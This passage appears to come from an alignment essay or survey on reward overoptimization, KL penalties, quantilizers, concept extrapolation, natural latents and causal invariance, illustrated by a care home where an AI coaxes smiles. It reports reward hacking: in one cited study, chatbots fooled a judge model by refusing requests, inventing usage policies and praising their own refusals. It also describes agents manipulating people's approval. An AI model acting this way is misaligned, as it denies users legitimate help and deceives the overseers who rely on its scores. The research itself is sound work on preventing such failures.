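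The curves show what happens when a chatbot's outputs move away from the examples. Because the gold model in both studies is fixed, the curves leave out any effect of those outputs on the people who judge them.

### Charging for distance

Developers commonly limit the drift with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the price of each nat. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\lambda}$. If one answer scores two points more than another, training multiplies its relative odds by about 7 when $\lambda$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. An answer that the original chatbot would never give stays impossible.

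*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking, but a larger penalty is not always better. In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already making hacks rarer. A strong penalty cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to the original mix of honest and hacked answers.

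A penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the original chatbot.

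To see why, take a chatbot that behaves as before except that it gives answers with an error above $t$ in a share $10/t$ of cases. This adds at least about 10 points to its average score, however large $t$ is. The cost in divergence depends on how rare such errors were to begin with:

| Error size $t$ | Share of answers affected | Cost if the original chance was $1/t^2$ | Cost if the original chance was $e^{-t}$ |
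|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the penalty becomes negligible as the errors get more extreme. Nearly all the answers are unchanged, so their true value stays about the same. With the light tail in the last column, the penalty for this trick never becomes negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the errors and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound.

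Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of the models would score too highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have moved the policy about 13 nats from the original model, as far as picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about both models, but the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also warn that later sources of reward may have heavier tails. Their theorem shows that bad policies with a small penalty exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Capping the reward prevents this particular failure.

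### When the familiar policy is itself learned

The penalty keeps an agent close to a base policy, which for a language model is a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation does not guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitation gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance because its training data cannot rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes does what they never do.

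The gap matters most in situations without precedent. An ideal imitator gives some weight to every hypothesis that fits its data, including the hypothesis that people behave normally until some event $E$ occurs and then do whatever maximises reward. If $E$ has never happened, past data can't count against this hypothesis. It gets less weight than ordinary ones only because it takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe. When $E$ happens, an agent can switch to maximising reward, and this adds about $\Delta$ bits of divergence in total, however long the agent continues. More data hardly helps, because it takes a long time to run out of simple events that have never happened.

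Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral tends not to rule out simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. The researchers call the results bad but not catastrophic, and think systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. The theorem is more worrying for a system that acts on the world than for one that only answers questions, because a system that acts can cause an unprecedented event itself.

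### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than it was in a starting distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. Designers choose a distribution $\gamma$ over ordinary actions, such as the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. A 1% quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top 1%, keeping the relative probabilities they have in $\gamma$.

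The guarantee takes two lines to prove. If the quantilizer uses the top fraction $q$, it takes each action $a$ with probability $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$, because it discards the rest and scales up what remains. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary action in 100,000 causes a disaster, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's actions does. A maximiser has no such limit, and will take the disastrous action every time if it has the highest score. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. It also rules out the heavy-tailed trick in the last row of the table, which makes an extreme error ten million times as likely, far above the limit of 100.

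This guarantee makes a quantilizer less useful. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% average 3.4. Allowing ten times as much harm therefore gains only 0.7 standard deviations. A quantilizer also cannot find a cure that no human would try. The guarantee depends on $\gamma$, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. For example, a hundred times the harm of ordinary surgery would be intolerable.

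### Many ordinary actions

Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The care home shows why this matters for the instance population. Suppose a carer visits each of the 450 unwell residents who aren't smiling. Human carers coax a smile on 1% of these visits, and nothing else they do affects who smiles. The home then replaces the carers with a quantilizer, which it scores by smiles.

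| Who makes the visits | Residents coaxed | Residents smiling | Share of smiling residents who are well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human carers | 4 or 5 | About 505 | 89% |
| 1% quantilizer, choosing each visit separately | 450 | 950 | 47% |
| 1% quantilizer, choosing the whole round of visits | About 11 | About 511 | 88% |

When the quantilizer chooses each visit separately, it coaxes every resident. Coaxing becomes 100 times as common as it was with human carers, the most the bound allows. If the round's harm were the sum of separate harms to the residents, it would also be at most 100 times as large. But the smile stops indicating wellbeing only because so many residents have been coaxed, so this harm comes from the combination of visits. The quantilizer is certain to coax all 450 residents, which human carers would do with probability $0.01^{450}$.

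Applying the limit to the whole round restores the guarantee, including for changes to the population. It also removes nearly all the benefit, because even the top 1% of ordinary rounds contain only about 11 coaxed smiles. If coaxing were an effective treatment, the same limit would let the home cure only about 11 people instead of 450.

The bound weakens further if developers relearn $\gamma$ from the home's latest records. A second 1% quantilizer would start from the first one's behaviour, so an action could become 10,000 times as likely as it was with human carers. Limits on each training step have the same weakness. The reinforcement learning algorithm in the OpenAI experiments discourages each version of the chatbot from moving far from a recent one, but the divergence from the original still grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

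### When a concept splinters

An agent that has to act in unfamiliar situations to be useful needs some way to apply its concepts there. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a goal break down or stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation then has to extend the goal to those cases.

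In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns its reward from pictures in which smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". The AI then becomes able to change the writing and produces unsmiling people labeled "happy". Expression and text always agreed in the original pictures, so the AI had no reason to distinguish them. Armstrong proposes that when the AI notices they can differ, it should generate several candidates for what the reward was supposed to track.

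Many candidate features can fit the same training data. Suppose every training image shows either one zero above another or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also serve to classify the images. New unlabelled images show which distinctions matter. If some have a zero above a 1, the learner has to decide whether to classify by the top digit or the bottom one. It has to choose between the left and right halves of the digits instead if those start to vary separately.

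An old concept may have one reasonable successor or several. "Temperature", for example, came to mean both a quantity in physics and how hot or cold something feels. Armstrong's favourite moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which followed from the writers' idea even though it contradicted what they meant.

Armstrong is optimistic about one important case, an AI trained on videos of happy people. The best explanation of its reward could be "make videos like these", but he expects "make actual people happy" to be among the next simplest explanations for an AI with a good model of the world, and far simpler than anything about stock prices. He says he has not proved this, and that no theory guarantees either that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail. He regards the question as largely experimental.

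### Classifiers that agree on the old cases and disagree on the new ones

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turned the idea of several candidates into a practical method, DivDis. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could learn the animal and another the background, and both would label every training picture correctly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

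DivDis trains a neural network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. It needs labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and minimises

$$\sum_i L_i + \lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i,\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i R_i$$

$L_i$ is head $i$'s error on the old cases. $I(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the new cases, which is zero when one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead of low mutual information would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. $R_i$ discourages a head from giving every new case the same label. People then label the new cases on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

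Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds where every water bird in the training set had water behind it and every land bird had land. They measured each method's accuracy on the group of birds it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, while three other ways of training a pair of models scored between 33% and 36%. DivDis used 16 extra labels, and even with four it beat two rival methods that had 128. On tumour images from a hospital not in the labelled data, it scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the next best method.

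DivDis did not always outperform other methods. On a set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55%, while a rival reached 81% when its developers could tune it with group labels. Still, DivDis offers a practical way to recognise some of the cases that the old labels don't settle, which neither freezing nor refitting provides. An agent could ask about those cases and decline to act on them until somebody answers.

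The heads can disagree only about features the system records. If the care home doesn't record why a resident is smiling, no head can separate coaxed smiles from the rest, so disagreement among the heads won't prompt the system to ask about them. The best head may also be wrong if none has learned the intended concept.

DivDis also needs a sample of the new cases, and an optimizer's new cases don't exist until it creates them. The agent could instead run the heads on a plan's predicted results before carrying it out, which would work to the extent that its predictions included the features that matter. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. Doctors insert the drain as treatment, so a classifier that learns to detect it can miss the patients who still need treatment. These untreated patients already exist, so a developer can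 collect their X-rays and ask a doctor about them.

### Who can answer

If an agent makes a million decisions a day and its heads disagree on one in a thousand, it has 1,000 questions to ask each day. An optimizer that seeks out unusual cases will have more. That number may be manageable, because one answer can settle every case that depends on the same distinction. In the tumour experiment, a few labels were enough to choose between heads for a dataset with about 600,000 unlabelled images. The number of questions becomes unmanageable if each new case raises a new distinction.

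People have no ready answer to some questions, such as the one Terri Schiavo's case raised. An agent that chooses which cases to ask people about can also shift their standards.

Developers increasingly have a stronger model answer instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to train chatbots. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, the familiar curve appeared, with the training score rising and the gold score eventually falling. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the chatbots.

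When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score stayed high, so an overoptimization curve would have shown nothing wrong. But the answers showed that the gold score was wrong too, because the chatbots had learned to deceive the gold judge. A chatbot would refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising its own refusal, even though Liu and colleagues had already put a rule against such tricks in the judge's instructions. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public test, where a chatbot with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much more capable model from Google.

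The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback as the chatbot changes slows overoptimization, but with smaller gains each time. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the process for clinical counselling and creative writing. During training, a language model regularly reads the chatbot's answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. Training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests, while training with the penalties could continue for longer and gave better results. This works for bad habits that the language model can recognise, but Liu and colleagues' chatbots succeeded with a habit that two strong judges mistook for good answers.

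Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it asks a trusted person for help whenever it is uncertain what that person would do. An agent held close to this imitator would avoid anything the person might not do. They prove that this would avoid the failure they found, but the ideal version requires too much computation to run, and nobody has tested an approximation. Even the ideal version would be only as good as the person's answers. If an assistant in the care home proposes a treatment that no doctor understands, the doctor can refuse it, and the residents then miss any benefit it would have had. The doctor could also test it without understanding it, by trying it on a few volunteers and examining them afterwards. But examining residents will not settle whether the assistant should change what they want, because the change may include making them approve of it.

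## Tying a concept to causes and structure

The care home's assistant can coax residents into smiling without curing them because a smile is only a sign of wellbeing. If "well" refers to a condition beneath the signs, changing the signs does not change what the word means, and a system that had learned the condition would not count residents as well just because they had been coaxed into smiling. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several things that might fix a concept's meaning, including ancestry, hidden structure and causes.

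### Descent

The reader who replied to Armstrong's *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* that penguins are birds by descent also argued that panguens, as hybrids descended from penguins and mammals, do not change how penguins themselves are classified. The reader found the lizard-mammal hybrids a harder case, because a breeding programme that leaves out humans does in a way create a new group, the non-human mammals.

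Another reader asked how this would work for an AI that is supposed to increase the number of happy humans. Its designers could not require happy humans to have an origin free of AI influence, because influencing people's lives is the AI's job. The defence was that happy humans need only be "causally downstream from humans". But an AI could model its molecular smiley faces on human faces, which would make them downstream from humans too. The objector thought that descent works for birds because people can say what the causal process was, namely evolution without any AI involvement.

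"Downstream" is too weak, since a statue is downstream from its model. Requiring human parents would exclude statues and smiley faces, but it would still admit a creature at the end of a long line in which an AI had altered each generation slightly, even if nobody alive today would recognise the creature as a person. HeLa cells, which laboratories have grown since 1951 from a tumour of Henrietta Lacks, are also a difficult case because they descend from a human being but are not human beings.

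Descent also leaves open where a group begins. The ancestors of birds include reptiles and, much earlier, fish, so taxonomists have to choose a starting point. One common choice is the most recent common ancestor of all living birds, and everything descended from it counts as a bird. A furry animal that engineers bred from penguins would then be a bird. This definition is hard to manipulate because it ignores what the animals are like. But people value human beings at least partly for what they are like, including their ability to think and suffer.

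All 1,000 residents of the care home have human parents, so defining "human" by descent correctly includes them all, but descent can't determine whether they are well. Smiles can also be defined by their cause, and counting only smiles caused by wellbeing would exclude the coaxed ones. But that definition relies on the concept of wellbeing, which has to be defined some other way.

### Words for a hidden nature

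Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (lectures from 1970), and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that some words refer to a hidden nature their users may know nothing about. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. He held that visitors from Earth who called it "water" would be wrong, even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two liquids apart. People on Earth use the word for the liquid in their own lakes, so it covers whatever shares that liquid's underlying nature, which turned out to be H₂O.

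Some medical words, such as "cured", plausibly work like this. A drug that stops the cough and fever of bacterial pneumonia but leaves the infection in the lungs has not cured it, even if every examiner thinks it has. A system that learned words this way would treat its examples as samples of something to investigate. It could discover that some of the original labels were wrong, which it could not do if its only aim was to fit them.

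This requires the samples to share one nature, and for some words they don't. Putnam's example was jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Samples can also share more than one nature. A glass of water is a sample of H₂O, of a liquid and of a drink, and which of these a word covers depends on its speakers' interests. For "happy", scientists might find one brain mechanism behind all the samples, or several, or one that also operates in people nobody would call happy.

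A word's reference can also change. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island, which it names today, though nobody intended the change. Suppose an AI secretly replaced the water in every lake with XYZ. The next day "water" would still refer to H₂O, but after people had drunk and studied XYZ for some centuries, it would probably refer to XYZ. Someone who had kept a bottle of the original water could show that the lakes had changed, but it is hard to say what one could keep as an original sample of "what people want".

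### Clusters that a mechanism holds together

A species has no chemical formula to define it. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd described such kinds as homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that some mechanism keeps together, with no single property being essential. Penguins, for example, resemble each other because they interbreed, share ancestors and develop in similar ways. Boyd's account adds to Yudkowsky's clusters an explanation of why the cluster exists, which helps distinguish fakes from real members. Armstrong's toy robot has a painted smile and the right hormones, but nothing in it connects the hormones to the smile.

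But the mechanisms are part of the world, so an optimizer can change them. Armstrong's genetic engineers change which animals penguins can breed with. The penguins have changed kind if interbreeding holds the kind together, but not if ancestry does. Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that human interests partly determine where one mechanism ends and another begins. If so, facts about mechanisms alone cannot settle which animals belong together.

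Boyd applied the same idea to morality. On his view, goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. These tend to support each other, with help from mechanisms such as mutual respect and democratic politics. A weak optimizer that improves one of them will therefore usually help the others, but a strong one could break the connection. For example, an AI companion might give people such reliable affection that they stop seeing their friends.

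Boyd also held that a moral word refers to whatever properties regulate its use over time, in a way that tends to make people's beliefs about those properties more accurate. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to guide their conduct, as people on Earth do. On Earth the properties that regulate these words concern the results of actions, but on Moral Twin Earth they concern duties, partly because its people feel more guilt and less sympathy. If "right" worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things and could not disagree, but Horgan and Timmons think they clearly would disagree about what to do.

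The two planets could also be one planet before and after an AI has changed people's feelings. On Boyd's theory, "good" might come to refer to something new, and then the later people would be right to call it good. If Horgan and Timmons are correct, the earlier people can still say that the later ones are mistaken, but then an AI can't find out what "good" refers to by studying what regulates the word's use. Janice Dowell replied in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016) that people's intuitions about the words of an imaginary language are poor evidence of what those words mean. Her reply weakens Horgan and Timmons's objection, but it doesn't show that the things people call good share a hidden nature. A developer who relied on such a nature would need evidence that it exists.

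### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask what two good predictors must have in common, rather than asking about meaning. They note that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have largely narrowed down what it might refer to before they hear it. Perhaps the world contains structure that almost any learner would represent.

A latent variable is a quantity in somebody's model that they do not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but their models may have quite different latents. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent, whatever it is, contains the information in hers. Her latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires it to account for everything the observations have in common, so that they are independent once its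 value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy requires each observation to be enough on its own to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The translation theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal Alice's latent, so her latent is independent of itself and must be constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's has to be a function of either.

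Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded so that it shows a six half the time, and someone rolls it in two batches of 100. A fair die gives about 17 sixes per batch and a loaded one about 50, so anyone who answers "loaded" when a batch has more than 32 sixes will be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Each batch therefore reveals the type of die almost perfectly, and once the type is known, one batch gives no further information about the other. Now suppose a large neural network predicts the same rolls. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that if a researcher found activity inside the network that, once known, made the two batches independent, that activity would have to encode the die's bias, though it might encode other things as well.

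Real signs are seldom perfect, so the theorem also has an approximate form. If $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains once $B$ is known, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the errors in mediation and redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, and does the same again. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first winner to within about 0.12 bits.

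This matters for values because people care about things like friends and trees, which are latents in their models of the world, not the quantum fields that make them up. An AI meant to pursue what people care about has to find those latents in its own model. If people's latents are natural, the AI makes the same predictions as people do, and its own latents satisfy mediation, the theorem guarantees that the AI's model contains people's latents in some form.

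*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* considers how two minds could also settle on the same categories. A customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The bartender might sort drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, so the customer could point at a blue drink and get a pink one. Suppose instead that both look for groups in which all the drinks share a natural latent and have no information in common with drinks in other groups. Any two drinks that share information must then go in the same group, so there is at most one way to form the groups, and pointing at one drink is enough to identify its category.

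The same rule makes the categories easy to disturb. One new drink that shares information with both the beers and the vodkas would merge them into a single group, which might have no natural latent. Armstrong's hybrids connect birds to humans in the same way. For simplicity, the post assumes that both minds see the same drinks and start with the same background knowledge.

### When the agent sets one of the signs

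Now suppose an agent earns a reward for sixes in the second batch and places the die by hand with the six on top. The second batch always shows 100 sixes, so it leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the die is loaded, and redundancy fails. The two batches are also independent without conditioning on a latent, so Bob can predict both well with a model that has no variable for the type of die. The die has not changed, and the first batch still reveals its type, but the theorem no longer guarantees that Bob's model contains the concept.

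Even before the assistant arrived at the care home, a smile was an imperfect sign that a resident was well. Knowing whether a resident smiled left 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether they were well. After the assistant has coaxed 400 residents into smiling, knowing this leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as not knowing whether the resident smiled.

Using more signs helps. An earlier version of the paper by Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, in which the latent must stay as well determined after someone removes any single observation. With three batches of rolls, the weaker condition can survive some tampering:

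| Batches the agent sets | Each batch alone reveals the die | The others reveal it when any one is removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| One of three | No | Yes |
| Two of three | No | No |

An observer who doesn't know which batch is false can trust the majority, as long as the agent has faked only one. But if the agent's reward depends on the majority, it has a reason to fake two. Checking more signs still makes cheating more difficult. Faking a resident's smiles, appetite, sleep, blood tests and conversation all at once may be harder than curing the illness.

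Signs may also determine less than people care about. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a foggy mirror and goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature satisfies only a looser condition that allows for noise. The post claimed to prove that whenever a latent satisfies the looser condition, there is another latent that the observations approximately determine. The proof contained an error, but a computer-checked proof of the result followed in August 2026. In the example, this second latent is roughly whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror. If people cared about the exact temperature, an AI could not work it out from those two signs.

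An agent can satisfy both conditions and still change the concept. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a latent between random samples of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. If breeders replaced every dog with a new kind, two samples of the new dogs would match just as well, and the new dogs' shared properties would also be a natural latent. The theorem lets two observers of the same population translate between their concepts, but it doesn't keep a concept the same when the population changes.

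A developer could detect such a change by comparing a sample from before deployment with one from after it. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which part of the state stays constant for a long time while the rest gets scrambled, and the constant part is a natural latent between the earlier and later states. The breeders have left alone whatever both samples of dogs reveal. If a property that used to be the same in every sample now differs between the old and the new, something has changed it, but the comparison doesn't show whether the change is bad.

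### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell found that its conclusion can fail badly if Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly. The counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million. If the channel works, the output equals the input, and the natural latent is all million bits. If it is broken, the output is noise unrelated to the input, so the natural latent is empty.

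Alice is almost certain that the channel is broken and gives only a $2^{-50}$ chance, about one in a quadrillion, that it works. Bob is almost certain that it works and gives the same tiny chance that it is broken. The KL divergence between their distributions is therefore only about 50 bits. Each person's latent is natural under that person's own distribution to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent contains nothing, while Bob's contains a million bits, and the gap grows without limit as the message gets longer.

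Wentworth and Lorell suggest several possible solutions. One is to replace KL divergence with another measure of closeness, since two people who disagree about whether a channel works do not intuitively have similar beliefs. They are reluctant to do this because KL divergence fits well with information theory. Another is to construct each latent by a particular random resampling of the observations. Alice's and Bob's latents then still differ in how much information they usually contain, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the message. Wentworth and Lorell later added a proof that some agreement of this kind always holds, although the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

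*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that Alice and Bob make different predictions, so they could settle the matter by experiment, and sending one message would be enough. In the comments, Wentworth and Lorell add that the version of the theory in the story about the bar, which measures information by the length of computer programs, avoids the problem. In that version, the difference between the two agents' starting assumptions adds to the error, so a difference of 50 bits increases the error by about 50 bits.

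Some readers doubted that the result was a defect. One argued that a little evidence should sometimes change people's concepts, as when a short paper reports a decisive experiment about the brain. The reader also suggested comparing distributions by whether they lead to similar recommended actions, which would mean accounting for the effects of interventions.

That suggestion suits an optimizer, because two models can match on everything anyone has observed and still give different predictions about the effects of an intervention. Experiments will usually lead people and an AI to agree about existing cases, but not about coaxed smiles when nobody has coaxed one yet.

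### Predictors that survive interventions

Causal invariance offers a way to choose between such models. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that if $Y$ has direct causes $C$, then

$$P(Y \mid C)$$

stays the same under any intervention that does not act on $Y$ itself. A predictor based on the effects of $Y$ has no such protection. Smiles stop predicting wellbeing when someone coaxes them, while an infection goes on predicting illness. One can therefore look for causes by collecting data under several conditions and keeping the predictors whose relation to $Y$ never changes.

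The care home could do this deliberately. It runs two short trials, one in which an assistant coaxes smiles and one in which it coaxes residents to finish their meals, and a doctor examines everybody each time. These are the shares of residents whom each sign classifies correctly, with invented figures for the stairs:

| Sign of wellbeing | Ordinary conditions | Smiles coaxed | Meals coaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
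| Smiles | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Finishes meals | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Climbs stairs unaided | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If most of the records came from ordinary conditions, normal training would still produce a concept based on smiling, while training for invariance would produce one based on climbing stairs. Simple retraining had no such preference for invariant features when it moved from smiles to meals. But climbing stairs is an effect of being well, not a cause. Its link to being well held under the interventions tried so far, but another could break it. An assistant that gave residents stimulants, for example, might get the unwell ones up the stairs too.

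Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They labelled handwritten digits as low or high, changed a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured the digits. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A model trained the ordinary way relied on colour and scored about 17% on the test. A model trained with their method scored about 67%, and the best possible score from shape alone was 75%. The method could work because colour was slightly less reliable in one training set than in the other.

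If colour had been equally reliable in both, the data would have given no reason to prefer shape. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that, even in a simple linear setting, the method may need more training conditions than there are misleading features. In more complicated settings, it can fail badly when the test data differ too much from the training data, and an optimizer that finds new ways to influence people keeps producing such data.

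In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

The proof recovers the agent's causal model from its choices. Suppose a nurse has to say whether a resident is ill, and gets a point for a correct answer. The staff have made everyone on the ward smile, and 80% of the residents are ill. The staff then replace a share $q$ of them with healthy people. The nurse should answer "ill" until $q$ reaches 37.5%, where $0.8(1-q)$ falls to one half. An observer who sees the nurse switch at that point can calculate the original 80%. If the nurse switches at the same point when the staff have instead stopped everyone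 from smiling, the nurse must know that smiling does not affect illness. With enough comparisons of this kind, the observer can recover the causes of everything that matters to the score.

This gives reason to hope that capable systems will understand the difference between a cure and a coaxed smile. But the theorem assumes a system that copes with an enormous range of shifts, and one that copes only with the shifts it has met may have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also applies only to decisions that do not change the circumstances that determine their score. The nurse's answer meets this condition because it does not affect anyone's health, but the assistant's actions do affect it.

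### Which causes people value

A complete causal model of the care home would show that treatment improves health and that jokes only produce smiles. Richens and Everitt's theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it applies equally to an agent whose goal is healthy residents and one whose goal is high scores. Both agents need the same causal model, and the second would use it to find the easiest way to raise its score.

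Causal knowledge lets a system ask people better questions. If the system knows how someone can smile without being healthy, it can describe a home full of smiling, untreated residents and ask people whether they want that. Nearly everyone would say no. The system could not have got this human judgement from its causal model alone.

People disagree about other questions even when they agree on the causes. An autopsy found that Terri Schiavo's brain weighed about half as much as doctors expected, which settled much of the factual dispute about her condition. People still disagreed about whether it had been right to let her die.

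Robert Nozick asked readers of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected them to refuse to plug in, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. If so, people value some of the causes of their experiences as well as the experiences. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their lives outside it, nearly half chose to stay. Nozick's readers and De Brigard's students had the same information about what the machine does. An AI seeking people's approval of the machine would get more of it by putting them in the machine before asking.
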